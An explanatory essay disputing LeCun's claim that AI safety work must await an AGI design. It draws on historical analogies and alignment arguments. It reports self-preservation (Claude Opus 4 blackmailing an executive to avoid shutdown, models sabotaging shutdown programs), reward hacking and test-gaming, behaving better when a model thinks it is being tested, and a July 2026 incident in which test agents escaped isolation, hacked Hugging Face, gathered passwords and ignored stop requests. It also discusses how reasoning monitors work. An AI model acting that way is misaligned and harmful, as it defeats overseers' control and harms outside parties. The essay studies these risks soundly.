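Once people agree on a definition, though, they can argue about facts. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd thinks AI clearly doesn't meet the standard that employers would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. If AGI means a machine that can do virtually all the intellectual work a capable human can, the rejected research projects and the lack of lasting learning count against calling any current system an AGI. The people who announced its arrival in September mostly had something to sell, and Marcus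 had a bet and a reputation at stake, so none of them is a neutral judge.

Sceptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, mostly researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone can agree with them and still expect AGI within 20 years, as Sutskever does. The respondents also answered about a year and a half before Astra, and "current approaches" now include far more training by reward.

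### Limits that did not last

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, and that no text explains this because it is so obvious. He said even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. His example failed within about a year, when language models were answering questions about it correctly. He may still be right about physical understanding in general, because models that can describe the result in words may fail to notice when a video shows it incorrectly.

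ARC Prize's staff have reported that Astra proved them wrong in expecting, before they launched ARC-AGI-3, that AI would keep needing many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. OpenAI's mathematical results in 2026 have also made it very hard to maintain, as a sceptic still could in late 2025, that language models had not produced a single correct and original idea in any field despite generating trillions of tokens.

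In each case, people predicted from how developers train models that models would not do something, and then a model did it. This doesn't show that every remaining limit will disappear. For example, a model's parameters are verifiably frozen during use, and they will stay frozen until developers change that. But the claim that a model with frozen parameters could never do a scientist's job is a prediction, like LeCun's about the table, and it deserves less confidence than the fact that the parameters are frozen.

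## Whether danger and precaution depend on knowing the design

LeCun thinks it is too early to work on controlling machines smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making AI systems do what people intend, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). That month LeCun told a researcher who had just left OpenAI, apparently Leike, that before urgently working out how to control systems much smarter than us, we need "the beginning of a hint of a design" for one that is smarter than a house cat. He explained the comparison in an interview later that year, summarized in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. A cat has a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory, and some ability to reason and plan, and he said the leading AI systems had none of these.

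He also compared AI to aviation, in a passage that Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reproduces. He imagined someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on how to control aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at close to the speed of sound. He argued that it would have been hard to make such aircraft safe before anyone had invented the turbojet, and that engineers later did so through decades of careful refinement. He expects AI to be made safe in the same way.

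LeCun claims both that there is no danger yet, because nobody has a design for anything smarter than a cat, and that nobody can do useful safety work without a design. Either claim could be true without the other. A plague endangers people who don't know how it spreads, and a city can make rules about fire exits before a theatre is designed.

### What people could have done in 1925

In his comparison, LeCun wrongly says that no aircraft had crossed the Atlantic non-stop by 1925. John Alcock and Arthur Whitten Brown did so in June 1919. The mistake doesn't defeat his argument, since nobody in 1925 could have designed a safe jet engine, but people at the time knew more that was relevant to jets than he suggests.

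For example, railway engineers already knew about one of the dangers, metal fatigue. In the 1850s and 1860s August Wöhler showed that an axle can break after many thousands of small loads, none of which would break it alone. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and in 1954 two Comets broke apart in the air, killing 56 people. Investigators put a Comet's cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. De Havilland's engineers knew about fatigue but had badly underestimated the stress around the cabin's openings. An old, general fact about metal applied to a machine that nobody in 1925 could have designed, but engineers needed tests on the real machine to learn how serious the danger was.

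Some precautions needed even less knowledge of the design. The US Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced federal pilot licences, aircraft inspections and accident investigations, which are as useful for jets as for biplanes.

LeCun is right that refinement made flying very safe. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) puts the rate at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but notes that it took 50 years to cut the death rate roughly a hundredfold. Engineers learned much of what they needed from crashes, which killed only the people on board and a few on the ground. *Six Thoughts* argues that AI is developing too fast for existing institutions to make it safe by default, in which case developers may not have 50 years to refine it.

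### A reactor and a bacterium

Physicists proposed a way to control nuclear reactors before anyone knew how to build one. In May 1939, five months after the discovery of fission, Hans von Halban and F. Adler warned in *Nature* that a chain reaction in uranium might explode, and suggested adding cadmium to control it. Nobody yet knew how much uranium a reactor would need or what should surround it. But cadmium absorbs neutrons, which a uranium chain reaction needs whatever the reactor's design.

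In December 1942, Fermi's group ran the first reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. They controlled the reaction with rods covered in cadmium, one of which would slide in automatically if the reaction grew too fast. A physicist stood by with an axe to cut the rope that held another rod out of the pile, and three men waited above with a cadmium solution to pour over the pile.

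They also knew the reaction would probably grow slowly enough to control. In 1939 physicists in Washington had found that under 1% of the neutrons emerge seconds after a nucleus splits rather than at once. In the Chicago pile each reaction led to about 1.0006 more on average, and a neutron released at once took roughly a thousandth of a second to cause the next reaction. If all the neutrons had come out at once, the reaction would have grown by a factor of 1.0006^1000, about 1.8, every second, and by about 4 × 10^15 in a minute. Because the reaction needed the late neutrons to keep growing, it doubled only about every two minutes, and a man could stop it by pushing in a rod by hand.

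Biologists faced a less certain danger in the 1970s. By 1973 they could cut DNA from one organism and put it into bacteria, and some worried about creating a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. They adopted precautions from laboratories that already handled dangerous germs, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. For riskier experiments they wanted bacteria weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory.

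The biologists at Asilomar had no design for a dangerous bacterium and didn't know whether any of their experiments could produce one. But they knew that bacteria need food and that a barrier that stops ordinary germs would also stop altered ones. Their fears proved mostly exaggerated, and from 1979 the US government relaxed its rules as researchers found no unusual hazard in their experiments. So people can take precautions without knowing the design of what they fear, but they may take more than they need.

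LeCun could reply that these scientists were much closer to their dangers than AI researchers are to AGI. By 1975 biologists had the technique they were worried about, and Fermi's group was standing next to its reactor. Von Halban and Adler's proposal is a better counterexample because they made it three and a half years before the first reactor, though they already had good evidence that fission released the neutrons a chain reaction needed. Both the biologists and the physicists found a fact that held for every version of the thing they feared, and useful early work on AGI would need a similar fact.

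### Goals written as formulas

Many early ideas about AI safety assumed a design in which programmers write the machine's goal as a formula and the machine chooses whatever action scores best. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was one of the first organisations to study the dangers of AGI. Its *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* illustrates the problem using a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and it floods the workshop.

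Suppose the broom's formula gives a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The formula leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. It also never gives the broom a reason to stop. If the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, another bucket might make it 99.99% sure, which would raise the expected score from 0.999 to 0.9999. The broom fetches another bucket because nothing in the formula lowers the score for doing so.

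Researchers proposed fixes that also relied on the formula. A designer could subtract points for side effects, or add a term that made the machine indifferent to being switched off, so that it had no reason to prevent or cause a shutdown. These fixes don't transfer directly to a language model. Its developers use a formula to score its answers during training, but the finished model has no line of code that specifies its goal and no place to add a term.

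Amodei, Olah and colleagues assumed less in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They listed five practical problems that could cause accidents in machine learning systems, including harmful side effects and "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Reward hacking requires only that developers select behaviour by a score that differs somewhere from what they want.

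The argument that gaining resources helps with most goals needs even fewer assumptions about the design. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom later developed it. A machine that plans well and has almost any lasting goal is usually more likely to achieve that goal if it has more money, computing power and access, and if nobody switches it off. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

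A simple calculation shows why most possible goals would give a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose a machine could end up in any of four situations, one where it is switched off and three where it stays on, and its goal ranks them in random order. The chance that it stays on in the top-ranked situation is 3/4. With 999 situations where it stays on instead of three, the chance is 99.9%. But training doesn't choose goals at random, and developers can reward a machine for stopping when told to. The calculation therefore gives a reason to expect resistance to shutdown by default, but no estimate of how often it will occur.

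LeCun also rejects the default. *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* quotes him as saying that AI systems would "have to be specifically designed" to want to take over, and that we will obviously design them not to. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence brings a love of power, but it doesn't address Omohundro's argument that a machine without any love of power would still seek resources to do its job.

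| Idea | What it assumes about the machine | Does it apply to a language model? | Does it apply to LeCun's design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the formula for the machine's goal | Programmers write the goal as a formula | No | Yes, in the cost module |
| Watch for reward hacking | Training or planning raises a score | Yes | Yes |
| Expect it to seek resources and access | It has a lasting goal and plans well | When it works as an agent on a long task | Yes |
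| Expect it to behave better in tests than in use | It can tell a test from real use | Yes | If it becomes capable enough |

### What trained models have done

Reward hacking has proved a real and stubborn problem. About ten years ago, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to circle, collecting the same targets, instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a much more capable agent that OpenAI told to recreate a piece of software. The agent found a previously unknown flaw in the testing system, used it to get the original software, and submitted a copy for a high score. OpenAI also found that such complicated cheating became more common during one training run because training rewarded it.

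There is weaker evidence that models seek resources and resist being switched off. In June 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave 16 models control of email at fictional companies. In one version, Claude Opus 4 learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. That September, Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a program that was about to shut them down, in order to finish a simple task. They did this even when told not to interfere, in up to 97% of runs, though the rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions.

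These tests were contrived, and the models' training data included many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, so the models may partly have been imitating fiction. The results show that trained models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use. Anthropic also ran a variant in which Claude Opus 4 had to state whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed in about 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it said it was a test. This fits the old worry that a machine might behave better when it thinks it is being watched.

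The best evidence from outside such tests comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and passwords that might be useful to the whole group. Omohundro's argument could explain this, but so could habit, since training had already rewarded agents for probing the systems around them. Either way, nobody at OpenAI had designed them to do it, so LeCun was wrong if he meant that such behaviour has to be designed.

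The broom example was only partly accurate as a prediction. Language models usually interpret instructions as people intend, including what is left unsaid, and few would flood a room just because nobody told them not to. In July, some agents described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in their written reasoning before continuing with it. Yet most of the agents already had the right answer to their task and carried on for days because they believed the grader might require something more. This resembles the broom adding water to a cauldron that is almost certainly full, although these agents contained no formula like the broom's.

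### Work without experiments

A sceptic can accept this record and still say that safety work without experiments is nearly worthless. In the autumn of 1942 Fermi's group built more than a dozen smaller piles, which couldn't sustain a reaction, and used the measurements to predict almost exactly when the full reactor would start. People who worried about AGI in 2010 had no similar experiments. They proved theorems about idealised machines, and developers now use hardly any of that work to train models. Omohundro's idea has held up better, but until there were capable models to test, nobody could say whether it described a common problem or a rare one.

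LeCun has made this argument for years. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him comparing worry about superhuman AI to worry about turbojet safety in 1920 and saying safety will come from "a process of iterative refinement".

In November 2016, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, suggested a way to study AGI's safety before its design is known. He considered the possibility that people could build AGI with existing methods, using more computing power and better tuning but no new idea about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic AGI" and put its chance at more than 10%. If AGI might come from known methods, researchers can experiment now on smaller systems that use them. If they can't make those systems safe, it is unwise to assume they could make bigger ones safe.

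Christiano also put a limit on how much researchers lose by not knowing which training method AGI will use. Suppose the most likely of several methods has a 25% chance of being the right one. If researchers study only that method, knowing the answer in advance would make their work at most 1/0.25 = 4 times as useful. This is a strong reply to people who say we know too little to start, provided there are only a few serious candidates. If the most likely method had a 0.1% chance, the factor could be as high as 1,000, and it might be better to wait.

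Christiano's own work supports his view. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of short clips, about 900 in all, and asking which clip in each pair looked more like a backflip. Developers later used a similar method to train ChatGPT to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The method also made language models much easier to sell, so it may have brought AGI closer as well as making current systems safer. Because the work was experimental, it supports the sceptic's view that experiments matter, but it undermines LeCun's view that experiments have to wait for a design of AGI.

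A method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones. Taylor et al. (2016) argued that a solution is unsatisfactory in the long run if it depends on the machine failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. By that standard, a test that works only while a model doesn't realise it is being tested will eventually stop being useful.

### Byrnes and LeCun's own design

LeCun's 2022 paper described a design with six modules, two years before he said there wasn't a hint of one. Parts of that design are barely specified, but it was detailed enough for somebody to look for dangers in it.

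Steven Byrnes did this in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). "Alignment" means making a machine's aims match what people intend. Byrnes focuses on the part of the cost module that people would build in permanently, which gives the machine something like pain, hunger, curiosity and pleasure in human company. The machine chooses actions it predicts will keep this cost low.

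He first considers hunger. A robot that has a drive to keep its battery charged, and predicts that people might not recharge it, has a reason to get control of its own power supply. Pain and curiosity raise similar problems. Removing them might not help, because a machine without curiosity might never learn much, and because a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell also gives it a reason to gain resources.

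LeCun's paper briefly suggests adding kinder drives, such as pleasure at seeing people happy. Byrnes tries to work out how an engineer would build such a drive. People could watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each scene from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" Engineers would then train a network to predict these ratings, freeze it, and put it in the cost module.

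The network would be reliable only for scenes like those people had rated. Byrnes imagines a machine that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin, so that they praise it constantly. The network might give this scene the highest scores for joy, praise and company. The machine's estimates of how well its plans will turn out could be wrong in the same way, since an inventive machine will evaluate plans unlike anything in its experience.

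Planning makes these errors much more dangerous, because the machine searches for whatever scores best. Suppose the network wrongly gives a perfect score to one terrible plan in a million. Someone who checked 1,000 plans at random would probably miss the mistake. A machine that compared ten million plans would find about ten of these terrible plans and rank them above any good plan that scored less than perfectly.

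Byrnes admits that he had to guess what LeCun intended. A reader objected that the cost module would receive the machine's own description of a scene rather than raw video, which might make errors less likely. Byrnes agreed that this could help, but pointed out that people would then have to rate descriptions they might not understand. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to LeCun's design that might solve the problem, and argues that studying the design is good practice even if nobody builds it. So people could criticise a design, defend it and try to repair it before it was built.

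None of them has shown that a repair would work, and the sceptic can say that finding out would take experiments. But Byrnes argues that the order of research matters, because if people learn to build every other part first and leave the cost module until last, they may know how to build a powerful, callous machine before they know how to build a kind one. He compares this to engineering a new intelligent species without knowing how to make it care about people, and thinks the rest of the project should stop until someone solves that problem. Because people are sometimes kind, he believes a solution probably exists, but he warns that a machine might need a human body and upbringing to turn out the same way.

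### Thresholds that name abilities

LeCun's claim that there is no danger yet assumes that danger depends on intelligence. One Slashdot commenter pointed out that a coronavirus is much dumber than a cat. A machine could likewise be dangerous because it is very good at one thing, even if it has no lasting memory and would be very bad at what cats do well.

AI companies define danger in roughly this way. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls a model's ability at hacking "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out:

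- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

Neither condition depends on how the model works or whether it is an AGI, so OpenAI could apply them to LeCun's six modules or a simulated brain. Google DeepMind also sets its framework's thresholds by what a model can do.

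On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level. In tests run by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

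OpenAI's classification of Astra as dangerously capable is good evidence that a company can identify a serious danger without a theory of intelligence or an agreed definition of AGI. OpenAI was judging its own product, and such a label can be good advertising, but the classification also delayed the company and lost it customers, so it probably wasn't just a boast. It doesn't show that Astra would attack anyone unprompted, which depends on the model's tendencies as well as its capabilities.

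### The intrusion of July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted without instructions to attack it. OpenAI was testing several models on a set of hacking problems, with fewer safeguards than in its products, on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Most of the activity came from an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra was not involved. The agents got around the isolation, left messages for one another, reached the internet and attacked outside systems to look for answers. They obtained some private data and broke into part of OpenAI's research network.

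The test had 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with each other. The agents seldom gave up. According to OpenAI, much of the attack gained them nothing, because the real grader didn't check for the extra evidence they were trying to fake or find.

People were slow to notice. The first message between agents dates from 12 May, and an OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May. But those who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise what it meant. An alert on 19 July led to the discovery, more than nine weeks after the first message and three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

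LeCun's comparison with a cat is little help in judging these events. If the research model was less intelligent than a cat, a machine below that level of intelligence can get out of its developers' control and do something that would be a crime if a person did it. If it was more intelligent, somebody had a design for such a machine about two years after LeCun said there was no hint of one. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that after results in mid-2023 his team could "already see the shape" of machines smarter than people. He has an obvious interest in saying this, and LeCun would probably say that OpenAI's models still lack what a cat has. Either way, waiting for a recognised design before working on control would have been a mistake.

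The incident doesn't refute everything LeCun said, since he was talking about systems much smarter than us. A Hugging Face engineer who investigated the attack thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. The agents also got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to stop, which doesn't suggest they could have resisted a determined human response.

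Nobody outside OpenAI has a full picture of what happened. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators should establish after such incidents, including whether agents tried to deceive people, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause.

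OpenAI used the incident to build a test where a model given very hard problems could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56% of runs and that Astra never did. This is encouraging, but if there were 100 runs, for example, zero attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Astra may also have recognised the test, in which case its good behaviour wouldn't meet the standard Taylor et al. set.

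Some of OpenAI's new precautions, such as stricter isolation from the internet, would work for almost any machine. Others depend on the current design. OpenAI monitors its models partly by having software read the reasoning they write out before acting. It reconstructed much of what happened in July the same way. A machine built to LeCun's plan would reason in abstract descriptions, so there might be no words to read.

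Once people noticed the July agents, OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the research model. A lasting loss of control would require machines that could keep operating while people who had discovered them tried to shut them down, and nothing in the incident shows that they can. Extinction would also require a way to kill people almost everywhere, including those with no connection to the computers under attack. LeCun's process of refinement worked in July, in that people survived a failure and learned from it. The people who worry most about AGI expect that some later failure will leave nobody able to learn from it. The July break-in, which ended with a security alert, is very little evidence either way.
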